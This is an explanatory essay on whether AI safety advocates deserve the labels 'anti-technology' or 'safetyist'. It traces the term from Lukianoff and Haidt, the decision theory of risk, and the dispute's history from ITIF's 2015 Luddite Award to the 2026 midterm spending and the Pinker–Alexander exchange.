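# Is AI safety anti-technology or "safetyist"? The charge, and how it fits the community's expected-value reasoning

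## What are AI safety advocates accused of?

AI safety is the field of research and advocacy that tries to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Much of the work concerns existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. People in the field disagree about how likely these outcomes are and what to do about them. Most want AI companies to take more precautions than they would on their own, and some want development to slow down or stop.

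Since about 2023, AI safety advocates have been accused of being against technology and of being "safetyists", people who want to remove every source of risk from the world, whatever must be given up to do so. Toner (2025) rejects both charges in *We’re Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, though she thinks there is plenty else to criticise in AI safety. She describes the people she knows in the field as nerdy early adopters who admire the industrial revolution, which would be odd for a movement against technology. They are also very fond of reasoning in expected values and of bets like a venture capitalist's, which will probably fail but bring enormous returns if they succeed. She suggests this habit may come from the field's ties with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by comparing causes quantitatively.

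Helen Toner, who published the essay that May, sat on OpenAI's board when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. She adds a note for readers who still believe she acted as part of a safetyist plot. She writes that the board dismissed him because he had not been consistently candid. She is therefore vouching for people she knows well, and has faced the same charge herself. Her answer may be right, but it needs checking because she doesn't back it with a survey or a list of grants.

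### Who belongs to the AI safety community

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström distinguishes the two fields by subject matter. He describes AI safety as dealing mainly with what happens once AI is capable enough to rival humanity for control, and AI ethics as dealing with harms from present systems, such as bias, deepfakes and the loss of privacy. He admits that the border between them is loose.

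The AI safety community includes people with quite different jobs and aims. Safety teams at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind work to make their companies' models behave as intended. The effective altruism movement has supplied many of the researchers, and its funders pay for much of the research. Policy groups draft and promote rules such as transparency requirements, whistleblower protections and outside audits. Some campaigners want companies to pause or end work on the most powerful systems.

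That last position is newer than outsiders tend to assume. Until about 2022, Häggström writes, talk of slowing AI down was more or less taboo among safety people because they feared looking like Luddites (after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s). If he is right, fear of the anti-technology label influenced what the community would say in public well before the present quarrel. He also remarks that the heads of the three leading laboratories signed a public statement on AI risk in 2023 but kept racing each other. A single verdict on attitudes to technology seems unlikely to fit both those executives and a campaigner who wants their training runs halted.

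Other critics make the reverse complaint, that safety advocates love technology too much. Émile Torres, a writer on AI ethics whose views Häggström discusses, holds that the AI safety community and the accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, grew out of the same family of techno-optimist movements. On this view, safety advocates who now call for a slowdown will join the race to superintelligence as soon as they believe they can control the result. Häggström finds some support for this picture in the behaviour of the laboratories, but he rejects the hostile use Torres makes of it. The community is so mixed that critics on each side can probably point to somebody who fits their accusation.

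### Where the word "safetyism" comes from

The word "safetyism" began in an argument about American universities. In *The Untruth of Fragility*, the opening chapter of *The Coddling of the American Mind*, Lukianoff and Haidt (2018) use it for a culture or belief system in which safety has become a sacred value. In the book's *Acknowledgements*, they credit the word to Pamela Paresky, a writer who joined the project early on as Lukianoff's chief research officer at FIRE, a free-speech organisation.

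The definition has two parts. First, people in such a culture treat safety as a sacred value, one they will not exchange for other goods, so they refuse the trade-offs that other practical and moral concerns require. Second, they refuse however small the danger is: "'Safety' trumps everything else, no matter how unlikely or trivial the potential danger." *The Safety Police*, a magazine article by Haidt and Lukianoff, gives the same definition word for word, so it is fair to hold users of the term to it.

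Their main example is a preschool in Virginia that in 2009 banned nuts and anything from a factory that processed them. Jonathan Haidt, whose son was starting there, asked whether any child in the class had a nut allergy. The teacher cut the discussion short, saying the rules applied whether or not anyone did. The chapter then describes a trial, published in 2015, of 640 infants at high risk of peanut allergy. Half the parents kept their children away from peanuts, and the other half fed them a peanut snack at least three times a week. By the age of five, 17% of the children who avoided peanuts had the allergy, compared with 3% of those who were given them.

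Lukianoff and Haidt make a causal claim as well as a complaint about priorities. They argue that children are "antifragile", the statistician Nassim Nicholas Taleb's term for things that need stress to grow strong, and that protecting them from every stress leaves them weaker. The charge Toner reports includes only the refusal to make trade-offs. Applying the causal claim to AI would require a separate argument. Small failures of AI systems may well teach people how to build better ones, but no one would be left to learn from a failure that killed everyone.

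The charge also departs from the original target of "safetyism". Lukianoff and Haidt were writing mainly about emotional safety, and about students who treated disagreeable opinions as a danger, whereas someone who fears that AI will kill people is worried about safety in the older, physical sense. Lukianoff and Haidt mostly admire the pursuit of physical safety. They call the falling danger to American children in the late twentieth century a great triumph and approve of the car seat laws that all fifty states passed between 1978 and 1985, though they allow that the concern with physical safety may in some ways have gone too far.

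The chapter borrows the psychologist Nick Haslam's idea of "concept creep", in which a word such as "trauma" spreads to milder cases and to related ones. "Safetyism" has spread in a similar way. A writer in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) describes critics who now use it against any attention to safety, and who mock padded playground equipment and school crossing guards. Used this way, the word means little more than that the speaker finds something too careful. It isn't always an insult. Häggström calls people on his own side "AI safetyists" throughout his essay, without irony, and ends by urging them to unite with AI ethicists.

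### Expected value, variance and attitudes to risk

Toner's reply to the charge of safetyism is based on expected value. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a donor can fund one of two projects. Project A will certainly save 10 lives. Project B has a 5% chance of saving 400 lives and otherwise saves nobody. B's expected value is 0.05 × 400 = 20 lives, twice that of A. A risk-neutral donor ranks options by expected value alone, and so picks B despite its 95% chance of saving nobody.

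The two projects also differ in variance, which measures how widely the outcomes scatter around the expected value. It is the probability-weighted average of their squared distances from that value. A's variance is zero, while B's is 0.05 × 380² + 0.95 × 20² = 7,600. The square root of that, the standard deviation, is about 87 lives, more than four times the expected value. B is the kind of high-variance bet that Toner has in mind when she mentions venture capital.

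A risk-averse donor will give up some expected value for a narrower spread of outcomes. She would choose a third project that is certain to save 20 lives over B, while a risk-neutral donor would be indifferent between them. If her aversion is strong enough, she will even prefer A to B, giving up 10 expected lives for certainty.

People can be risk-averse for more than one reason. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) describes two coffee drinkers who would each rather have one cup than toss a coin for two cups or none. One cannot tolerate a second cup, so it is worth nothing to him. The other would enjoy the second cup as much as the first but wants a guaranteed minimum. The first reason applies to most people's money, since a second million changes a life less than the first did. It applies much less to saving lives, because the four-hundredth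 person rescued matters as much as the first. That helps explain how somebody can insure her own house, dislike casinos, and still be close to risk-neutral about what her donations achieve.

A risk-neutral person turns down a gamble when a possible loss is large enough to make its expected value negative, so being risk-neutral is different from liking to gamble.

### How safetyism differs from risk aversion and from precaution

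A risk-averse person will accept a gamble if the payoff is large enough. If project B's payoff rose from 400 lives to 40,000, its expected value would be 2,000 lives, and nearly everyone who had preferred to save 10 lives for certain would switch. A safetyist in the strict sense would still choose the certain 10, however large project B's payoff became.

Decision theory can make the difference exact. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms behaves as if she were maximising her expected "utility", a measure of how good outcomes are for her. One of these axioms, continuity, applies when a person ranks three outcomes in order, say a great benefit, life as it is now, and an injury. It requires that she find some gamble between the benefit and the injury, perhaps with a 99.99% chance of the benefit and a 0.01% chance of the injury,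 exactly as good as life as it is now. Someone who holds safety sacred finds no such gamble as good, however small the chance of injury. The coffee drinker with no use for a second cup breaks none of the axioms. His companion, who wants a guaranteed minimum, can violate another axiom, independence, and decision theorists still disagree about whether that makes him irrational.

In practice the two are harder to tell apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2000 theorem by Matthew Rabin about people who maximise expected utility. If such a person would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 however rich or poor she was, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum whatever. The first refusal sounds like ordinary caution, but a spectator might well call her a safetyist for the second. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence of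 safetyism. It would be stronger evidence if a person kept refusing as the danger shrank towards nothing and the benefit stayed large.

The precautionary principle is, roughly, the rule that people should restrict a possibly harmful activity until someone has shown it to be safe. It has stronger and weaker versions. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) describes a strong one, which 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others agreed on in January 1998. It says that when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and that whoever proposes the activity should bear the burden of proof. The participants complained that cost-benefit analysis and risk assessment give new products the benefit of the doubt. The United Nations' *Rio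 Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) contains a weaker version. Its Principle 15 covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage, and says states should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

Someone who thinks in expected values can easily accept the Rio version, because she gives weight to a 10% chance of disaster and has no reason to wait for proof before acting on it. She would disagree with the Wingspread version when a maker cannot prove that its product is harmless but the product's likely benefits far exceed its likely harms.

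Neither version amounts to safetyism, because both guide decisions while the evidence is unsettled and allow new evidence to settle the question. The preschool teacher's rule applied regardless of evidence, even if no child in the class had an allergy. Requiring a company to show that its AI system is safe before releasing it is precaution in the Wingspread sense. It would become safetyism if no demonstration could ever be good enough. That is a real possibility with a strict burden of proof, and critics are entitled to press the point.

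### Four questions inside one accusation

AI safety advocates are called "anti-technology" and "safetyist", often both at once, but these are separate charges. An engineer can love new machines and be too afraid to switch one on, while a sailor who accepts the danger of sailing around the world can refuse to own a telephone. The accusation combines four questions that need different evidence.

1. Does the community dislike technology? What its members use, build, fund and campaign for outside AI would bear on this. Their views on AI alone would not, since a person can fear one technology and welcome the rest.

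2. Does it dislike risk? Here the evidence is the gambles that people take with their own money, careers and organisations.

3. Does it refuse trade-offs? A person can be risk-averse and still bargain, so this needs its own answer. One would want to know whether safety advocates can name a danger small enough, or a benefit large enough, for them to say "go ahead". Some of them put the stakes so high that they may never say it, even though their method allows them to.

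4. Do its policies hold back progress, whatever its motives? Toner's short answer does not reach this far, because enthusiasts with excellent arithmetic can still write bad rules. Her own criticism of AI safety belongs here: she thinks that some of its proposals favour central control and stability at the expense of decentralised trial and error. For someone waiting on a medicine that better AI would have found sooner, this is the question that matters, and the temperament of the people who caused the delay is beside the point.

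## How did the accusation come to be made against AI safety?

### The Luddite Award

In December 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, published its ten nominations for the year's worst attack on innovation. ITIF (2015) listed people who warned of an AI apocalypse alongside activists who fought genetically modified food, campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, and the states that had restricted automatic licence-plate readers. The public voted for a month. The AI "alarmists" received 27% of the vote, and in January ITIF (2016) gave them its annual Luddite Award.

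Raw Story's *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'* (2015) reported that ITIF defined a Luddite as "someone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies". It isn't obvious that the winners fit this definition. Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, said that the best known of them, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, were not Luddites personally, and that hardly anybody invested as much in AI research as Musk. He complained that their talk of doom would nonetheless harm progress, by frightening politicians and the public into supporting less research and by encouraging people who really did dislike technology.

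Two of the people he was criticising, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, had already replied. Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Tegmark is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. Three days after the nominations, they pointed out in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (Russell and Tegmark, 2015) that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener had also worried about machines cleverer than people. They wrote that the word "Luddite" had lost its meaning if it applied to Turing, Wiener, Bill Gates and Musk.

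That rebuts a charge about temperament, which Atkinson himself dropped a few weeks later. They gave two answers to his real complaint. The first was that AI had attracted more investment than ever before during the two years when people were arguing about its dangers. The second was that the goal of their movement was "not to slow down AI research" but to make sure it could continue. The first answer is decent evidence against a funding panic, though it can't show what investors would have done if everyone had kept quiet. The second stated an intention that not everyone in the field continued to share.

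Russell's best-known answer to the charge is a comparison with nuclear engineering, which he had begun to use before the award. In July 2015, Sophos News (2015) reported his call for AI students to learn to think about human values the way fusion researchers think about containment. He developed the comparison in a dispute with Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, who complained that gloomy predictions leave out benefits such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell (2016) replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that one might as well say that an engineer who studies meltdowns has forgotten about cheap electricity. Etzioni also likened people who worry about AI to weavers who threw their shoes into the looms. Russell answered in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*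 (2019) that nobody calls nuclear engineers Luddites for saying that a fission reaction needs control.

The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks that pointing out a danger means opposing the technology. It is a weaker reply to Atkinson, because an engineer can love reactors and still scare the public away from them. The comparison also depends on the engineer wanting the reactor to be switched on.

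### The word arrives in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Russell signed it, along with more than 30,000 others, and told TIME that expressions of concern like the letter had made governments receptive to the message that something must be done about safety. Critics could now point to a deliberate proposal to slow AI down, instead of having to argue that talk of its risks might do so by accident. The proposal came from the institute whose president had denied any such goal in 2015.

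On 17 April, the technology newsletter Pirate Wires published the essay that attached the word "safetyism" to the dispute (Hobart and Huber, 2023). Byrne Hobart writes about finance and technology, and Tobias Huber is a writer and company founder. In his introduction to the essay, the newsletter's editor, Mike Solana, said he was not a blind accelerationist and that concern about AI was generally justified. But he thought the AI safety people were "a little bit out of control", objected to talk of firebombing data centres, and suggested that safetyism might be more dangerous than any of the things they feared.

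The essay, *Against Safetyism*, opens by disputing the danger. In the paragraphs that RealClearBooks reprinted, Hobart and Huber describe the doomsday scenarios as extreme science fiction built on questionable assumptions, including that nobody can build safety measures into these systems and that a superintelligent AI will always turn evil. Few of the people they were criticising relied on either assumption. Russell has spent years on designs that would make AI controllable, which suggests he thinks it possible. In 2016, he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote that the risk need not involve malevolence. They said it arises when people deploy a system that pursues an objective more intelligently than those who specified it, and those people cannot undo the result.

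Hobart and Huber extended the charge in *Boom* (Stripe Press, 2024), a book about bubbles and technological stagnation. They admire large, risky undertakings, and *Technologies of Transcendence*, an extract from the book, describes revolutionary technologies as spiritual endeavours. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…*, they write that AI safetyism has become so dominant in Silicon Valley that the obsession with alignment, by inhibiting progress, could become "an existential risk in itself". They also cite opposition to nuclear energy, fracking and space exploration as examples of scepticism about progress, and conclude that safetyism endangers civilisation.

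Lukianoff and Haidt used "safetyism" to mean a culture that will not trade safety for anything else. Hobart and Huber later used it for scepticism about technology in general, which makes "safetyist" and "anti-technology" nearly the same accusation. They also argue in their opponents' own style when they say that excessive caution may itself be an existential risk. Judging that claim means comparing one danger with another, which an AI safety researcher who thinks in expected values should be willing to do.

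In a discussion at Roots of Progress, a newsletter that favors technological progress, one participant declined the label "safetyist" and called the choice between safetyism and its opposite a false dichotomy. The participant also praised the nuclear industry's containment units, the same comparison Russell made.

### Andreessen and the accelerationists

The most prominent accuser in 2023 was Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the web browser company Netscape and of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In June he published *Why AI Will Save the World* on the firm's website to try to head off regulation. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023) reports that the essay was his answer to a "hysterical freakout" in Washington.

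Andreessen says that AI is math and code owned by people, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He divides the people who disagree using an old distinction from the history of Prohibition between Baptists, who sincerely believed that alcohol was harmful, and bootleggers, who made money from the ban. He thinks the sincere believers in killer AI have formed an apocalyptic cult. He counts many professional AI safety researchers among the bootleggers because they are paid to be alarmed, and he expects large companies to use the movement to shut out competitors.

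Little of this is about safetyism in the strict sense. A cult member may be wrong about the facts but have ordinary views about trade-offs, and a bootlegger may not be afraid at all. Andreessen comes closest to the charge of safetyism when he complains that the believers demand drastic precautions because nobody can prove that a catastrophe won't happen. He asks what evidence would show that they are wrong, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. Those are fair questions to ask someone who wants to stop a technology. His comparison of AI to a toaster is a weaker argument, because a system doesn't have to be alive to pursue a badly chosen objective.

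Andreessen's second essay, the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", followed in October. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes its list of enemies, which he says are names for a sixty-year campaign against technology and life. The list includes "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "de-growth". The Axios columnist noted that Andreessen's firm had a written code of ethics and that he sat on the board of Meta, which employed a large trust-and-safety staff. The columnist took the quotation marks around the terms to mean that Andreessen thought they were decent ideas that others had carried too far.

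Andreessen's manifesto also has a moral argument, that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths and that preventing an AI that would have saved someone is "a form of murder". A critic at Fortune (2023) asked who was calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and asked about the lives AI might end. The critic conceded that a few people do take a wholly negative view of AI, and named Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who saw no good use for generative AI. Whittaker co-founded the AI Now Institute, a centre of the AI ethics movement, and does not belong to the AI safety community.

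A looser, mostly online movement alongside Andreessen called itself "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a play on effective altruism. Its members called their opponents "doomers" and "decels", short for decelerationists. Some members were relaxed about whether humans would stay in charge of what they built. Toner mentions them in a footnote as an example of where enthusiasm for dynamism leads if one stops caring about human agency. Justen cautions in *A guide to the AI tribes* that the camps of 2025 grew out of ones that existed before ChatGPT, and that opinions within each camp vary a good deal.

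OpenAI's board dismissed Altman a month after the manifesto. It gave few details, and Rob Wiblin told Toner on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the technology industry was blindsided and confused. Toner, one of the directors, had ties to effective altruism, and many people concluded that directors who feared AI had tried to stop a company that was building it. Toner denied this. Her denial at least matches the reason the board gave on the day, whereas a safetyist plot would require a second, concealed reason. She said on the podcast that the board had made hundreds of small decisions that weekend, and that she basically stood behind the big ones.

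### From essays to politics

In 2024, SB 1047 gave both sides a concrete proposal to argue about. The California bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Andreessen's firm was among its opponents, who said it would stifle innovation and open-source software. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Some opponents accepted that advanced AI could be dangerous but thought the bill was a bad one, so opposing it didn't necessarily mean thinking its supporters were safetyists.

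The White House took up the charge after the change of administration. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He said that such conferences tended to be too risk-averse and that the future of AI would not be won by hand-wringing about safety. He was objecting to European regulation as much as to fears of extinction. Days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the US government renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

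That October David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Like Andreessen's bootlegger, the company Sacks described spreads fear for profit. Such a company would be cynical, but it would have no difficulty with trade-offs. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, made the opposite accusation in a series of private lectures in San Francisco that autumn. According to press accounts of recordings, he said that this century's Antichrist would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, and he gave as examples the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety. Thiel saw the danger in sincere fear, because people frightened of catastrophe would accept a world government that promised them peace and safety.

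Tactics may also explain some of the hostility. *The Devil You Know*, by Leicht, describes how the technology investors around Trump pick fights where they risk little. They dropped out of the July 2025 push for a moratorium on state AI laws once the public started paying attention and defeat looked likely. Leicht thinks this pattern helps explain their antagonism towards AI safety. If he is right, the accusation may not be a considered view of anyone's attitude to risk.

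### The midterms, and after

In August 2025 investors and executives set up Leading the Future, a network of political committees. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) explains that the network copied the cryptocurrency industry's method of spending heavily against candidates who favour regulation. By its own account, the network raised $125 million in five months. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave $25 million.

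Supporters of regulation also had a committee, Public First, which drew money from Anthropic and other AI safety advocates and spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterms, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. The sharpest contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June, where Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law. Public First spent $15 million to support him, but he lost. NDTV Profit describes both networks as unabashed promoters of AI funded mostly by tech money, which makes it hard to present the contest as one between supporters and opponents of technology.

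In September, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. By then, the people who wanted to restrain it included the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who were asking for outside checks on their own most powerful models.

The public was less friendly to AI than either network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported at the end of October that the committees were changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties. According to HR NEWS, Sledge also found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In the exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, including Wiener, who wrote SB 1047.

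Of Leading the Future's 48 candidates, 41 won, many of them in safe seats. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI money lost, presumably counting a different set of races. The South Carolina bet was on Senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. A committee close to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on her race, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

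The winning candidates Miller and colleagues describe campaigned against data centres and the political power of technology companies. They won in a year when Democrats were doing well nearly everywhere, and voters can resent a nearby data centre without having an opinion about superintelligence, so it would be a mistake to treat these results as a verdict on AI safety.

A more recent form of the charge is about power. On the day of Anthropic's stock-market debut, a writer at Dossier argued that "AI safety" is an Orwellian name for AI control. The writer was responding to a "MisAnthropic Statement" in which Tegmark and other safety campaigners accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to gain commercial and political power. The writer saw two factions, one wanting Anthropic to win the race and the other wanting the race stopped, and thought both would take decisions about AI away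 from ordinary people. This argument has little to do with fear of risk. It is a cruder version of Toner's own criticism that parts of AI safety lean towards central control.

### The trouble with the word "safety"

A simple explanation for the spread of the charge is that some people already distrusted the word "safety". On American campuses, people had used it to justify keeping speakers away, and at social media companies the "trust and safety" department removed posts. Someone who had spent years fighting these practices could easily hear "AI safety" as more of the same. That impression had some basis, since AI companies use much the same training to make a model refuse to tell a racist joke as to make it refuse to explain how to build a weapon.

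The texts partly support this. In his June essay, Andreessen writes that concerns about hate speech and misinformation are moving directly from social media to AI, and he warns against the "thought police". Vance promised in Paris that American AI would not become a tool of censorship. When the American safety institute changed its name, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security. Yet the institute mostly tested models for dangerous capabilities.

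In his June essay, however, Andreessen himself treats the fear that AI will kill everyone and the wish to control what it says as separate matters, answers them with separate arguments, and notes that the original AI safety people resented having the two mixed together. He wrongly claims that "AI alignment" is the newer term, for people worried about social harms. Researchers worried about extinction had used it for years, and Hobart and Huber use it in that older sense in *Boom*. By October he had put "existential risk" and "trust and safety" on a single list of enemies, with no sign that they differed.

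The field's name doesn't explain the earliest versions of the charge or some of the latest. ITIF's other Luddite Award nominees had to do with food, cars and surveillance, and the award had nothing to do with offensive speech. Hobart and Huber compare AI safety with the opposition to nuclear power, and Thiel was worried about world government. These critics would probably have objected just as strongly if the field had chosen another name.

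Safety advocates also object to the word "safety". According to *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay on the movement's politics, people worried about extinction first called themselves AI safety advocates, and then groups with smaller concerns took over the name. The British government seems to have drawn a similar conclusion when it renamed its AI Safety Institute. It kept the institute working on the most serious risks and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

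## What is the strongest case that AI safety holds back progress?

AI safety advocates' policies could leave people poorer, sicker and less able to cope with other dangers, even if every advocate loved technology and weighed risks without bias. Critics make four main arguments that the policies do have these effects.

### The patients nobody counts

In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, the US Congress began requiring drug makers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman found in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the number of new drugs introduced in America each year then fell by more than half. He argued that patients lost more by missing good drugs than they gained by avoiding bad ones.

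Critics of slow drug approval think regulators err toward delay to avoid blame, because the public can see only one kind of mistake. If an official approves a drug that kills people, reporters can find the victims. If he takes three extra years to approve a drug that works, people die of the illness they already had, and their families may never learn that a treatment existed.

The same could be true of AI. If better AI would bring forward a cancer treatment by five years, then holding it back means that people will die whom the treatment would have saved, and nobody will ever be able to identify them. A critic who argues this way can agree that advanced AI is dangerous but object that safety advocates count only the deaths that might come from going ahead. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people too often argue about AI regulation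 without mentioning trade-offs, and gives the campaign for a global pause in training as an example.

Researchers have tried to measure the harm from delaying new drugs. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and approvals sped up. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs that turned out to be unsafe caused the loss of at most 56,000.

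An AI safety advocate who believes in expected value has to count the deaths caused by delaying technology, since a death matters just as much if nobody learns its cause. But the victims of a future AI catastrophe are invisible too, so counting unseen people favours neither side until someone estimates how many there are. She can also point out that a regulator can limit the harm from a bad drug by withdrawing it, but nobody could correct the mistake of building an AI that killed everyone, including the patients waiting for a cure.

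How much a safety rule holds back progress also depends on which AI it delays. A limit on the few most powerful general models needn't slow a specialised program that predicts the shapes of proteins. This defence is weaker than it was a few years ago, because scientists are finding more uses for the general models. The argument from unseen patients works against anyone who assumes delay does no harm, but it can't by itself refute someone who has accounted for that harm and still thinks the danger from AI is larger.

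### Nuclear power

Critics of AI safety often cite nuclear power as the technology that caution ruined. Radiation regulators have long relied on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, so no dose is completely safe. They also require operators to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", a rule known as ALARA.

Together these leave a regulator with no obvious place to stop. If every dose does some harm, then any reduction helps, so the operator of a plant already well below the legal limit must still consider whether it could go lower. Under American guidelines, designers were to aim for airborne releases that gave a reactor's neighbours no more than about 0.05 millisieverts a year, while the average American gets about 3 millisieverts a year from natural sources. Critics add that whenever a company finds a way to save money, it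 can afford further reductions, which then count as "reasonable", so nuclear power never gets much cheaper than its competitors.

The rules also changed while plants were half built, so builders had to redo finished work and pay interest for extra years. Reactors that American utilities completed in the 1980s cost several times as much per unit of capacity as those from around 1970, even after adjusting for inflation. The American definition of ALARA does tell regulators to consider costs, and radiation rules were only part of the reason for the increase. Builders also became less productive and designed nearly every plant from scratch.

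Meanwhile people went on burning coal. Our World in Data, a research site, estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power causes about 0.03, including deaths from the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. By these estimates coal is roughly 800 times as deadly, so fear of reactors led to more deaths wherever it kept coal plants running.

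One participant in the Roots of Progress discussion of safetyism feared that AI would get the same "heavy-handed, badly informed regulation that has all but killed nuclear power". The participant who had praised containment units there credited them with helping to prevent casualties in the Three Mile Island accident, but blamed the industry's troubles on an approval system that gave regulators no incentive to balance costs against benefits. Someone can therefore admire nuclear safety engineering and still fear nuclear-style regulation of AI.

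Many AI safety advocates accept this history and would gladly see more reactors. They answer that AI is different because an error could not be undone. After a meltdown, people can leave the area, investigators can find the cause, and engineers can change the next reactor, but nobody would be left to do any of this after human extinction.

The difference is real, but it applies to fewer cases than people who cite it sometimes suppose. Opponents of nuclear power also warned of irreversible harm, such as waste that would stay dangerous for thousands of years, so each such claim needs its own evidence. For AI, the evidence would have to show that a system could escape human control and stay out of it. Most AI failures don't involve that kind of loss of control. A company can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, and the possibility of extinction is no reason to license that chatbot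 like a nuclear reactor.

The argument from irreversibility also doesn't answer part of the nuclear lesson. When reactors became too expensive, people got their electricity from more dangerous sources. If careful AI companies slow down, their customers may likewise turn to careless ones. A safety advocate needs an answer to that even if she is right that AI could kill everyone, and the answer will depend on who the rules apply to.

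### Alarms that came to nothing

People have predicted disaster from new machines many times and have usually been wrong. *Existential risk I don't get it*, an essay from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, recalls fears that elevators caused brain fever, that recorded sound harmed babies, and that the car, or "devil wagon", was on a mission to destroy the world. The writer thinks the fear of AI feels similar, though it is more intense and prominent scientists support it.

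This argument has some merit as a claim about probability. If most predictions that a new machine would ruin the world have been false, it is reasonable to start out doubting the next one. The critic can also explain why those predictions were false. Engineers test machines, find out how they fail and fix them, and they have good reason to do so because customers avoid dangerous products.

Freitas-Groff (2018) replied in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* that many mistaken predictions don't justify dismissing every such worry. A list of false alarms leaves out the warnings that proved correct, such as those from scientists about asbestos, leaded petrol and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The record is even less informative about extinction, because nobody would be here to read it if humanity had died out.

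This alarm also comes from unusually well-informed people. Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. That is a good reason to take the danger seriously but a poor reason to trust the 10% figure, because people who know how to build a system don't necessarily know how to forecast its effects on the world.

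Treating AI safety as ordinary engineering is more demanding than it sounds. The newsletter writer Zvi reports in *AI #188* that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, regards safety and alignment as engineering problems and so expects the labs to solve them. But when Huang considers that they might fail, Zvi says, he "turns into a safety hawk", because he is used to chips, which have to work every time. In most industries, engineers who couldn't show that a product was safe would hold it back. If AI companies did the same, many safety advocates would have much of what they want.

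### Pinker and Alexander

The best-known defender of this third argument is Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who expressed scepticism about AI doom in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). In a passage posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution as *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he called discussions of AI extinction "unmoored" from the history of technology and several other fields. He complained that people start with a couple of assumptions and then keep adding dubious ones.

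On 20 September 2026 Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write the forecast *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) called such debates a spectator sport and suggested that bets should be over verifiable predictions. He said he admired Alexander and agreed with him about almost everything, but stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". His first example was the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that uses human bodies as raw material in pursuing its goal of making paperclips.

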